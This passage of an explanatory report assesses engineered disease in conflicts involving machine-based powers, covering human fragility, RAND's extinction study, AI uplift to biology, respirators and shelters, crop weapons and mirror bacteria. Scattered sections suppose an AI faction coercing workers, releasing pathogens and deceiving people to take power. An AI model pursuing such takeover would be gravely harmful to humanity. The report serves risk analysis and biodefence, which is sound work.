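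The number of workers matters because small groups are much easier to shelter. Protecting a thousand workers would be like repeating NYISO's arrangement 27 times, although they might need to stay inside much longer and would need their own stores of food. Ten million workers spread across the world's mines, ports and power lines would be about as hard to protect as a country's population.

The earpieces might matter even more than the number. A disease that killed one person in ten today could kill specialists who would take years to replace. A power that could use earpieces to direct anyone through any job would need only enough healthy survivors. If it needed 100,000 workers and had 100 million people to choose from, a disease that killed 99% of them would still leave a million, ten times as many as it needed.

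This assumes that the power could get the survivors to the right places and that they would agree to work for it. Lee hopes people would not accept such an arrangement, and they would have even more reason to refuse if the power had released the disease. Cotra worries that once the number of people needed falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI faction might find enough who could be coerced or were willing to help.

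A machine-based power would be nearly immune to disease, but the people living under it would be as vulnerable as ever. It would have to shelter the workers it needed, but as it came to need fewer workers, it would protect fewer people.

### Could microbes attack the machines?

The US federal statute on biological weapons already covers agents that damage objects. It defines a biological agent to include microorganisms that can cause "deterioration of food, water, equipment, supplies, or material of any kind". UNODA's definition, by contrast, mentions only people, animals and plants.

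Engineers have long dealt with naturally occurring microbes that damage equipment and materials. Some bacteria speed up the corrosion of steel pipes and tanks. Fungi and bacteria grow where water collects in diesel or jet fuel, and can clog filters. A few microbes can digest certain plastics.

Microbes damage materials slowly compared with the pace of a pandemic or a war. Microbial corrosion usually takes months or years to do serious damage. In 2016 Japanese researchers described a bacterium that took about six weeks to break down a thin film of the plastic used in drinks bottles, in a warm laboratory. Microbes also need water, which operators keep away from electronics. A data centre's cooling water and backup fuel are more exposed, but operators already test and treat them.

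On IBM's figures, ordinary faults would probably disable most of a neglected data centre's servers before microbes did much to them. An engineered microbe might act faster than a natural one, but it would still need water, and how much faster it would act is conjecture. Microbial damage would be most serious if a human disease had already removed the maintenance staff who normally prevent it.

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient through small, semi-biological machines that copy themselves, perhaps before humanoid robots are good enough. This could make machines more vulnerable to disease. Eventually, AI systems might run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that could replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Lee accepts that sufficiently capable AI would probably find some new approach, but thinks developing it could take decades.

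Existing diseases probably could not infect machines. A virus reproduces by using its host's molecular machinery, and most viruses cannot do this even in species distantly related to their usual hosts. New parasites would be a bigger danger. If a machine can build copies of itself from its surroundings, a parasite might be able to hijack that process to copy itself instead. An enemy could design such a parasite, or one could arise from a copying error.

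A population of identical machines would be especially vulnerable, for the same reason that one disease can destroy a whole field of genetically identical crops. Designers could make the machines depend on an ingredient that only their factories supplied, but the machines would then lose the ability to reproduce from common materials, which was much of their advantage. If AI ever did take this path, it might be immune to existing biological weapons but still vulnerable to very similar ones.

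### Other ways to stop a machine

Computers can already infect one another. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus, built by researchers as an experiment, that uses AI models to break into computers and then runs those models on the processors it finds there. If a power ran its factories and army on copies of a few AI models, one flaw might affect all of them.

Shared flaws cause trouble even without an attacker. During Meta's training run, a bug in the software built into its storage drives prevented some of them from recording new data. Meta's systems could detect and remove the faulty servers because most servers still worked. A flaw that affected every server at once would leave no working servers to replace them.

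Machines also depend on electricity much more immediately than people do. Power failures were the biggest cause of major data-centre outages in a survey by the Uptime Institute (2020), partly because they affect everything on a site. Cotra mentions that a self-sufficient AI might have to prepare for geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field caused by the Sun. A severe storm could damage power grids over a wide area without making anyone ill, so people might survive it more easily than machines.

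An enemy could also destroy the machines with ordinary weapons. Power stations and chip factories are large, hard to move and slow to rebuild, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has remarked that the infrastructure machines rely on is also a liability. A human population that loses a third of its members can still have children, but an AI population that lost its only advanced chip factories would have to rebuild them before it could make new chips, while its existing chips wore out.

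## How vulnerable are human populations, and how far can they be protected?

The Black Death killed a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?* (2024). The Church and most kingdoms survived, and Europe's population had probably recovered within about two centuries.

Mass death means that a large share of people die but the survivors can still feed and govern themselves. Social collapse is worse, because the systems that supply food, water and power fail, and people who never caught the disease die too. Extinction means that nobody survives, or so few that they later die out. Arguments about biological weapons often confuse these outcomes, although there is plenty of historical evidence about mass death, little about collapse and none about human extinction.

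| Epidemic | Estimated deaths | Share of the population | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, Europe, 1347–1351 | Tens of millions | About one in three | Labour shortages and unrest, but most states survived |
| Smallpox, Mexico, 1519–1520 | 5–8 million | Uncertain, perhaps a quarter or more | The Aztec capital fell to Spain and its local allies in 1521 |
| Influenza, worldwide, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million, most often put at 50 million | About 1–6% | Severe disruption for weeks at a time, but no general collapse |
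| COVID-19, worldwide | 7 million reported, perhaps 15–30 million in all | Less than 0.5% | Recession and shortages, but essential services mostly continued |

The estimate for Mexico comes from Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and historians disagree about how many people lived there before the epidemic. Many of the Spanish invaders were immune because they had caught smallpox as children, so this is one of the closest historical cases to a war in which only one side can fall ill. But the Spaniards' local allies also caught smallpox, and the capital fell only after a siege, so it is hard to say how much disease contributed to the defeat.

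In 1763 Jeffery Amherst, a British commander in North America, plotted to exploit a similar advantage by urging another officer to give Native Americans blankets contaminated with smallpox. According to Transformer, about a hundred Native Americans died in the Ohio Country that year, but it is unclear how many the plan killed, since smallpox and other diseases were already spreading.

The Black Death may be a poor guide to how well a modern country would cope with the same losses. Most Europeans in 1348 lived close to the fields that fed them. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes how food production now depends on other industries. Farmers need fertiliser, fertiliser plants need electricity, power stations need fuel, and fuel companies need working transport and telecommunications.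 Without these industries, the land in many parts of the United States could not support the people who live there. No industrial society has lost close to a third of its workers to disease, so nobody knows how many deaths it would take to make one collapse.

### Could a disease kill everyone?

Another RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examined whether AI could kill every human. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). His team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one. They considered whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try.

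The team expected some people to survive a nuclear war, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. It concluded that deliberate global warming could kill everyone, because industry could in principle make gases powerful enough to leave the Earth uninhabitable.

Of the ways an AI might cause human extinction that Vermeer's team studied, they were least certain about disease. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team concluded that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, and that an AI might be able to spread them around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. To cause extinction, the AI would have to find those communities and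 infect them or kill them some other way.

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that his team considered a pandemic "a plausible extinction threat". The team's report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length, is more guarded. The team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. They also warned that a small surviving population could die out later, because it would be much less able to withstand the next natural disaster. Survivors might also avoid one another for fear of infection, making it harder to rebuild.

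The team listed four things an AI would need to succeed: extinction as its goal, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The last is close to what Cotra calls self-sufficiency. An AI without it would probably shut down during the pandemic, before it could go after the survivors.

RAND's conclusion about lethality is a judgement, since nobody has observed a disease that kills almost everyone and also spreads around the world. Patel and colleagues cite untreated rabies and pneumonic plague as natural diseases that kill almost everyone they infect. But rabies very rarely spreads between people, and modern outbreaks of pneumonic plague have stayed small.

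The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of blog posts that existential catastrophes of every kind are far less likely than many effective altruists think, according to the introduction to *Podcast interview with David Thorstad on existential risk*. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and many of them work on preventing extinction.

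Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues against the philosopher Toby Ord, who has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at about 1 in 30. Ord worries that as biotechnology becomes easier to use, the number of people who can use it may grow by a factor of thousands or millions, until it includes one of the very few who would want to kill everyone. Thorstad has also written that experts widely believe the risk is quite low, but his evidence about expert opinion is thin. It comes mainly from a group of health researchers at King's College, a panel that one of them convened, and one other team.

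The record of terrorism better supports the sceptics. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science a year, but the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills to use a biological weapon does not necessarily make someone want to use one. David Manheim, who runs an organisation that studies long-term risks, thinks the first question to ask about terrorism is why it is so rare.

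But this evidence is about natural outbreaks and small groups of attackers. A deliberate attacker could target the villages that a natural outbreak missed. The biologist Roger Brent and two colleagues, quoted by Genetic Literacy Project, called the coronavirus "an unthinking adversary" and warned that a disease designed by thinking adversaries might, in the worst case, kill more people worldwide than the Black Death did. Terrorists usually have few helpers, little equipment and perhaps one attempt before the police stop them. A state or an AI faction could have many laboratories, learn from its failures and try again.

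Ord and Thorstad also disagree partly about how rare the desire to kill everyone is. A machine-based power might do enormous harm without that desire, since it could use disease to weaken an enemy and not care how many people died.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to RAND from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, argues that an attacker can usually take control of a country without killing most of its people. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had taken control in this way could then kill everyone slowly, by any means.

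The comparison with Rotterdam is limited, because the Dutch surrendered when they were also losing to an invading army and expected more bombing. But it still shows a gap in RAND's approach. A power that wanted to win a conflict would care about how many deaths would end resistance, which could be far fewer than would cause extinction.

The reply also makes disease less important to the argument about extinction. To kill everyone, a power would need enough robots to search every island and forest for people who had survived the disease, and with that many robots it would hardly need the disease. So the risk of extinction depends at least as much on how far the attacker can reach as on how lethal its pathogen is. Mass death and collapse require far less reach, and are the more realistic dangers to protect people from.

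### What AI adds to biology

AI helps biologists in two main ways. Language models can explain laboratory methods and suggest why an experiment has failed. In spring 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, released a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, and OpenAI's o3 model scored better than 94% of the expert virologists who took it, according to Transformer. Biological design tools are more specialised programs that predict the shapes of proteins, design new ones or estimate what a mutation will do. They are harder for untrained people to use, although AI agents may soon operate them for users.

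A language model that scores well on biology tests does not necessarily help a beginner in the laboratory. In February 2026 the non-profit organisation Active Site published a trial in which 153 novices attempted five biology tasks. Some could use a leading language model from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. Participants often said that YouTube had helped them most.

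Those percentages amount to about ten people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Developers have also released much stronger models since then.

AI developers have become less confident that their models cannot help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help meaningfully. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices do severe biological harm. Two months later Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with the third level of its safeguards. It believed the model did not need the fourth, but said it was not sure how test results translated into real attacks. These precautions reflect uncertainty and do not show that anyone has become more dangerous.

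Little of this applies to a powerful state or an AI faction. Most of Active Site's novices could not do the laboratory work, whereas a state can hire people who do it every day. The Soviet Union ran its huge biological weapons programme without AI. A modern state would gain most from faster research and better design tools, which a trial of beginners does not measure. An AI faction might have more trouble with the physical work, but with capable robots or human collaborators it would not lack expertise.

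Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. Nobody can run a controlled trial of a state weapons programme, and governments keep much of the relevant intelligence secret. RAND has instead held exercises about a pandemic that begins when someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten of these exercises, with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. They can show how a government might respond to such a virus, but not whether anyone could make one.

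### How much time must protection buy?

The United States has spent most of its budget for medical countermeasures on drugs and vaccines, usually with one product for each disease, according to *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*. Each product can take years and billions of dollars to develop. This approach makes sense for known natural diseases, but an attacker can choose or design a disease for which no product exists.

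Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, proposes a different approach in *The four pillars* (2025). Every pathogen has to enter a body to harm anyone, and it has to spread widely to cause a catastrophe, which gives defenders a chance to detect it. So he recommends protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medical countermeasures that scientists develop once they identify the threat. He thinks the first three could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

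Patel and colleagues calculated how long such measures would have to hold. They imagined an airborne disease that kills everyone it infects, and a government that responds almost perfectly. Everyone except about 16 million vital workers avoids contact outside the home, and no worker stays away out of fear. The number of infections still doubles every 3.43 days, as it did in Hubei province after China locked down Wuhan. Starting from one case, half of the vital workers are infected after about 23 doublings, or 79 days.

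Even on the 79-day schedule, a vaccine would come too late, and an attack that infected many people at the start would leave even less time. Patel and colleagues assume that every American can get a vaccine 130 days after the first death, in line with an official target of 100 days to develop it and 30 days to make enough. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccine took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome, and scientists still have no effective vaccine for some diseases they have studied for decades.

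The 79-day figure is rough. The calculation ignores the fact that an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, but it also assumes far better behaviour than any country is likely to manage. Patel and colleagues doubt that such a severe pathogen is biologically possible. They chose it as a safety margin, so that defences able to cope with it would also cope with something milder.

### Masks and cleaner air

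The lungs are the hardest part of the body to protect. People can boil water, wash their hands and wait for a meal, but they cannot stop breathing while someone cleans the air. Snyder-Beattie compares the equipment that could protect them:

| Equipment | How many times it reduces inhaled particles | Price | Daily cost per person over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Less than 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
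| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered air-purifying respirator | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |
| Hazmat suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 |

He favours the reusable half-face respirator, a rubbery mask with replaceable filters. It can work for six months without new filters and last more than ten years in storage.

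Masks protect people much better if everyone in a room wears one. Patel and colleagues estimate how much of a pathogen a worker breathes in with a simple model, which in words is:

*dose = (infectious people × pathogens each one sheds per hour × air breathed per hour × hours in the room) ÷ (room volume × inward protection × outward protection × hourly rate of removal from the air)*

Inward protection is the factor by which the worker's mask reduces the particles they inhale, and outward protection is the factor by which an infectious colleague's mask reduces the particles released into the air. The model multiplies these factors, so two masks that each reduce particles a hundredfold reduce the dose ten-thousandfold. Snyder-Beattie thinks this might stop transmission between people even in the worst case.

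That may be too optimistic. Half-face respirators achieve average protection factors of about 100 to 1,000 in simulated work, but American regulators credit them with a factor of only 10, roughly what the worst-protected 5% of wearers can expect. If both people's masks performed that badly, the dose would fall a hundredfold instead of ten-thousandfold. Some models also release exhaled air through an unfiltered valve, so they do little to protect others. A beard can break the seal, and standard sizes do not fit small children.

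The United States has far too few masks for a long emergency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the number of essential workers at about 50 million. In 2022 the national stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95s, enough for about ten days if each worker used one a day. If only the 16 million workers RAND classes as vital wore them, they would last about a month, still much less time than it would take to get a vaccine.

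Reusable respirators would make the problem much cheaper to solve. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommends that the US government start by buying 200,000 for about $10 million, or $50 each. That would cover little more than 1% of RAND's vital workers. Snyder-Beattie wants 30 million, which he thinks could cost less than $500 million. That implies a price below $17 each, which is under the range in his own table, although he reports that some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5. Even at $50 each, 30 million would cost $1.5 billion, which a rich country could easily afford.

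Cleaner air helps people whether or not their masks fit. Engineers measure air cleaning in equivalent air changes per hour. One change per hour removes or inactivates about 63% of the pathogens in a room's air in an hour, two raise this to 86%, and three to 95%. Each extra change achieves less because fewer pathogens remain. Patel and colleagues recommend 2.5 in every vital workplace, which would remove or inactivate about 92%. Open windows, ventilation systems and portable filters can all contribute.

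Far-ultraviolet light might give much more protection. It inactivates microbes in the air, and the evidence so far suggests that it does not penetrate skin or eyes deeply enough to do serious damage, so lamps could run while people are in the room. In 2022 British and American researchers reported that such lamps reduced airborne bacteria by about 98% in a room-sized test chamber, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour. An office with furniture and moving people is harder to treat, and nobody has yet shown that installing the lamps across a city would stop an epidemic.

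Triethylene glycol, a vapour that appears to kill airborne microbes, might be faster to deploy. Snyder-Beattie notes that the United States already makes enough of it each year to treat the air in all its industrial buildings continuously, but he wants more studies of how safe and effective this would be.

### Early detection

Stockpiled respirators protect nobody until someone realises that a disease is spreading. HIV circulated for decades before doctors noticed it in the 1980s, because an infected person usually has no severe symptoms for eight to ten years. An airborne disease with a similar delay before severe symptoms could reach most of the world before anyone knew to wear a respirator.

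Metagenomic sequencing could shorten the delay. It reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so analysts do not have to know in advance which disease to look for. Patel and colleagues recommend sequencing waste from aircraft at ten major international airports and nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers every day. The aircraft waste alone would require 145 billion short sequences of genetic code a day.

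Snyder-Beattie aims to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, scientists would have to find it when only about one person in a thousand had caught it. He thinks initial programmes that achieve this could cost less than $100 million a year.

That figure is hard to check. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, another RAND study, found that officials lack evidence on what different systems would cost and how well they would work. It models three approaches, based on patients' symptoms, wearable devices and environmental samples, that use sequencing to identify the pathogen. Even a perfect system would only give a warning, which a government would have to believe and act on while hardly anyone seemed ill.

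### Shelters

Masks and social distancing work best against a disease that people catch from one another. They would be much less useful if the pathogen could live in soil, water and dust, as some scientists fear mirror bacteria could. People would then need clean places to eat and sleep, and those who went outside would need better protection than a half-face mask.

People can survive for years in places that keep out germs. David Vetter, an American boy with almost no immune system, lived for 12 years in sterile rooms and a plastic enclosure. Finland and Switzerland have built civil defence shelters with room for everyone who lives there. These are meant to keep out biological and chemical agents as well as protect against bombs. But the two countries have only about 0.2% of the world's population, and their shelters are useful only while the food lasts.

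Patel and colleagues propose pumping filtered air into houses, so that the higher pressure inside keeps contaminated air out. Snyder-Beattie suggests that families might do this themselves, with filters made from household insulation and the fans from their heating systems. He wants an ordinary group of people to be able to convert a building within two weeks, so that it admits between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the pathogens outside. He would spend $5–10 million a year to find out whether this is possible. The RAND team also recommends building and testing prototypes first, so shelters are the least proven part of either plan.

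The two plans are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected teams would be. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, helped pay for the RAND study. The study's acknowledgements also include Damon Binder and Adin Richards, whose research Snyder-Beattie relied on heavily.

*The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, proposed a larger budget of about $10 billion a year for its most ambitious programme, and predicted that this would effectively end the era of pandemic threats by 2030. The United States has since moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the federal health department's staff, according to Transformer.

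### How much of human fragility is permanent?

People must keep taking in air, water and food from an environment that a machine-based enemy could contaminate. Patel and colleagues note that people die after about three minutes without air, three days without water and between three weeks and three months without food. The enemy does not share this weakness, but that does not necessarily leave people at its mercy.

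People also cannot be restored from a copy, and no vaccine or shelter changes that. If a server fails, its owner can load the same AI model onto another one, perhaps within minutes, but replacing an electrician who dies requires somebody else to spend years learning the job.

People's risk of infection depends a great deal on the infrastructure they have built. In the nineteenth century, cholera repeatedly killed thousands of people in London and other large cities, until engineers separated drinking water from sewage. People in rich countries now hardly ever catch cholera from tap water. Snyder-Beattie observes that respiratory diseases still cause pandemics in wealthy countries, whereas public health measures have eliminated or greatly reduced waterborne diseases. Indoor air might eventually become as safe as tap water, although it is harder to clean because people contaminate it with every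 breath.

At $50 each, a respirator for every person on Earth would cost about $410 billion, less than half of annual US military spending. Buying them would not be enough to protect everyone, for the reasons already given, but the comparison suggests that masks are in short supply today because other spending has taken priority.

A persistent enemy is harder to prepare for than a single pandemic. Most of these plans assume that people have to hold out only until a vaccine arrives, but an attacker could then release a different disease, and the wait would begin again. Filters and respirators should still work against the second disease, which is a strong argument for relying on them, but food stores would keep shrinking. The enemy could also use ordinary weapons against vaccine factories or the power supply that runs a shelter's fans. A self-sufficient enemy could wait for years. Protection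 could therefore save many lives and still not be enough to win a long war.

Automation could also help to protect people. In a pandemic today, millions of workers still have to leave home to keep everyone else alive, and each of them can catch the disease and bring it back. Robots that ran power stations, treated water and delivered food would greatly reduce that number. A highly automated state might therefore protect its people from a pandemic much better than any country can today, provided that whoever controlled the robots thought it worth the expense.

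## What could engineered disease do to crops, animals and ecosystems?

Most of the measures that protect people from disease are useless for wild plants and animals. Nobody can fit wild animals with respirators, move a forest indoors or stop birds from migrating. Animals have to be reached one by one to be vaccinated, and ordinary vaccines would not work on plants, which do not make antibodies. The pathogen may also survive in soil, in water or in a species it hardly harms, and infect any plants or animals that arrive later.

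People have occasionally eliminated a disease from wild animals. Western European countries got rid of rabies in foxes over about three decades by leaving out bait containing vaccine. But a single species, the red fox, carried most of the infection and readily ate the bait. A disease that infects several hundred species would be far harder to stop this way.

### What single diseases have done

The chytrid fungus infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, through which they absorb water and salts. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, including 90 presumed extinct. Only about 12% of the surviving species showed signs of recovery. Other researchers replied in 2020 that the evidence for many of these cases was too weak to support the total, though the fungus has clearly devastated some species.

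The fungus can live in water and on amphibians that tolerate it, such as American bullfrogs. Biologists cleared it from a few ponds on Mallorca by removing the tadpoles, treating them and disinfecting the ponds, but they could not do this across a rainforest.

Chestnut blight, another fungus, reached North America on imported Asian trees, and a forester noticed it in New York in 1904. Within about fifty years it had killed some 4 billion American chestnuts. The roots often survive and send up new shoots, but the blight usually kills these before they mature. The species still exists, but the forests have lost one of their most common large trees, and more than a century of work has not restored it.

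Rinderpest, a virus of cattle and their wild relatives, did even more harm to people. It reached the Horn of Africa in the late 1880s and killed 80–90% of the cattle in many places. Ethiopian farmers lost the oxen that pulled their ploughs just as drought struck, and the famine that followed may have killed a third of Ethiopia's population.

Rinderpest is also the best example of successful protection. In 2011 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization declared it eradicated, making it the second disease to be eradicated, after smallpox. Vets had a vaccine that gave lifelong immunity, and later a version that did not need constant refrigeration. Animals that recovered did not keep carrying the virus, and herders wanted to save their cattle.

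Wild animals benefited too, although hardly anyone vaccinated them. The Serengeti's wildebeest population grew from roughly 250,000 in the early 1960s to about 1.3 million by the late 1970s, after vaccination of nearby cattle had removed the source of their infections. People can therefore protect a wild species from a disease that depends on animals they own, but chytrid and chestnut blight don't depend on such animals.

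Losing wild animals can harm people in ways that are hard to foresee. The economist Eyal Frank studied American counties where white-nose syndrome, a fungal disease, had killed insect-eating bats. In 2024 he reported that farmers there used about 31% more insecticide, and that infant deaths from causes other than accidents and violence rose by about 8%. The link to infant deaths is tentative because it rests on one statistical study.

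None of these diseases was a weapon. Trade and travel spread them to hosts that had never evolved resistance, and an attacker could exploit the same weakness without engineering. Evidence about engineered diseases comes mostly from very simple organisms. Richard Moulange, a British biosecurity researcher, told 80,000 Hours that scientists had used an AI model to design viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked better than the best natural ones the scientists knew of. Designing a disease that could wipe out a tree species would be much harder, and nobody has shown that AI can do it.

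### Weapons against farms

In the First World War, German agents tried to slow the Allied armies by infecting horses and mules supplied by neutral countries with diseases such as glanders. Armies relied on these animals to pull guns and carry supplies. The attacks seem to have achieved little, and they would be pointless against a modern army, which uses lorries instead. Automation might similarly mean that people were no longer military targets, but food would still be a target as long as there were people to feed.

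Later programmes mostly targeted food. During the Second World War, Britain prepared to infect German cattle with anthrax if Germany used biological weapons first. Before Nixon ended its programme, the United States stockpiled about 30 tonnes of wheat stem rust, intended for the Soviet wheat harvest, and a smaller amount of rice blast, intended for Chinese rice. The Soviet agriculture ministry ran a programme against crops and livestock. Iraq later admitted to UN inspectors that it had worked on a fungal disease of wheat, probably for use against Iran.

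Crop diseases do not make soldiers ill, and the victim may blame the weather or bad luck. But they can spread to the attacker's own fields or those of its allies. No state has demonstrably caused a famine this way, so the record shows what governments hoped for but gives little evidence of whether it would have worked.

### From crop loss to famine

Potato blight destroyed much of Ireland's main food crop from 1845, and about a million of the country's roughly 8.5 million people died. Ireland kept exporting food during the famine. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people. A plant pathologist later blamed a fungal disease of rice, but the economist Amartya Sen argued that the harvest had been only slightly below normal and that wartime inflation had made food too expensive for the poor.

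Crop loss therefore kills mainly through rising prices and government reactions. Governments that fear a shortage stop exports, traders hoard, and poor importing countries run out first. In 2007–2008 the world price of rice roughly tripled without any serious harvest failure. If other governments panicked, an attacker might need to destroy only a modest share of a staple crop to cause deadly shortages.

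A well-governed world could absorb a large crop loss for a year. Cereal stocks usually equal about 30% of the world's annual consumption, although China holds about half of them. More than a third of the calories in the world's crops go to animals, and people could eat some of those crops instead. Breeders can also replace a vulnerable variety. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of the plants shared one inherited weakness, and seed companies had largely solved the problem within two years. A disease that attacked several staples, or one that an enemy kept replacing, would be much worse, because stocks would run down before breeders caught up.

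Researchers have studied how to produce food without open fields, usually to prepare for nuclear winter or a volcanic eruption. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit, has examined seaweed, sugar from wood, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas or hydrogen. Senthold Asseng and colleagues calculated in 2020 that a ten-storey indoor farm could grow hundreds of times as much wheat per hectare as an average field, but that lighting would make the wheat far too expensive to compete. Bacteria are more promising. Dorian Leger and colleagues estimated in 2021 that using solar panels to power such bacteria could yield over ten times as much protein per hectare as any staple crop.

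Production of bacterial protein is still tiny. The Finnish company Solar Foods opened a factory in 2024 that can make 160 tonnes a year, which would feed fewer than a thousand people if they could live on nothing else. Feeding everyone this way would also take more electricity than all the world's power stations now generate on average. Eight billion people eating 2,100 kilocalories a day consume food energy at a rate of about 800 gigawatts. If the factories turned a fifth of their electricity into food energy, they would need about 4,000 gigawatts.

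So food produced without farmland could feed a small elite, or the few thousand workers of a machine-based power, long before it could feed a nation. It would also make people depend on the same power stations as the machines. In a war, an enemy could cut off their food by attacking the grid, and in peacetime data centres would compete with food production for electricity.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. They do not exist, and evolution could not produce them from existing life because it would have to reverse all of these molecules at once.

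In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, warned against creating them. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) write in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of them had at first doubted the danger. They fear that mirror bacteria would escape their hosts' immune systems and natural predators, both of which help keep ordinary bacteria under control.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Two of the scientists, writing in Think Global Health, compare recognising mirror bacteria to putting a left hand into a right-handed glove. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably provoke antibodies, and they resisted being cut up, which the immune system must do before it can display pieces of an invader. Ordinary bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body kills them,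 but mirror bacteria might survive and multiply. They might not need the adaptations that tie most pathogens to particular hosts, so they could infect an unusually wide range of species.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and keep infecting people, animals and plants from soil and water. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They add that the immune systems of plants and invertebrates, which would determine much of the outcome, are less well studied than those of vertebrates.

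Drugs and resistant crops would help only where people could use them. Mirror antibiotics might save a patient, but nobody could treat every forest and grassland, and the bacteria would keep evolving there. People could fight rinderpest through the cattle they owned, but mirror bacteria might have no comparable weak point.

In an informal online debate about AI risk, one participant guessed that if 50 experts could make mirror bacteria as a weapon, it might plausibly take more than 5,000 to prevent the bacteria from killing over 30% of humanity. He was less worried about antibiotics than about the death of most large plants. Others thought that mirror bacteria would be too hard to make, or that defenders could eventually counter them. The figures are guesses with no calculation behind them, and they are mainly useful as an illustration of how badly outmatched some people think defenders would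 be.

The scientists who gave the warning think it will be at least a decade before anyone can create mirror bacteria, and the two writers in Think Global Health estimate 10 to 30 years. Nobody can yet make mirror versions of all the necessary parts, or build even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. But according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* in The Straits Times, progress in synthetic biology and AI is bringing mirror bacteria closer, so estimates from 2024 may prove too long.

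### What the critics dispute

There is no mirror organism to study, so the evidence comes from individual molecules and from how ordinary bacteria behave. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the 300-page technical report behind the warning.

Much of the disagreement is about whether mirror bacteria could thrive in nature. They would start at a disadvantage because they could use fewer of the nutrients around them. David Bikard, a synthetic biologist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, thinks current data suggest they could survive, but says the environment might be toxic to them. British government science advisers say the bacteria's structure might also hinder some ways of infecting ordinary cells, according to the Russian-language news article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news).

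Specialists discussed these questions at a workshop in Washington in September 2025. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of the workshop, reports individual participants' views rather than a consensus. One said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Another thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism, and a third said it was too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk.

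Building a mirror bacterium to assess the danger would create that danger. Researchers could instead put ordinary bacteria in a chemically mirrored environment, which the Institut Pasteur says would answer many of the same questions safely. Until someone does this, the critics have good reasons to doubt that the worst case is likely, but they have not shown that it is impossible. A living mirror cell would also bring only modest benefits, because companies can already make useful mirror molecules for medicines chemically. Not building one would therefore sacrifice little, even if the critics are right.

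### What scientists and governments have decided

Scientists have acted faster than lawmakers. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Experts at a Paris conference that June agreed that nobody should create or fund it. According to Think Global Health, no known scientist still had it as a long-term goal.

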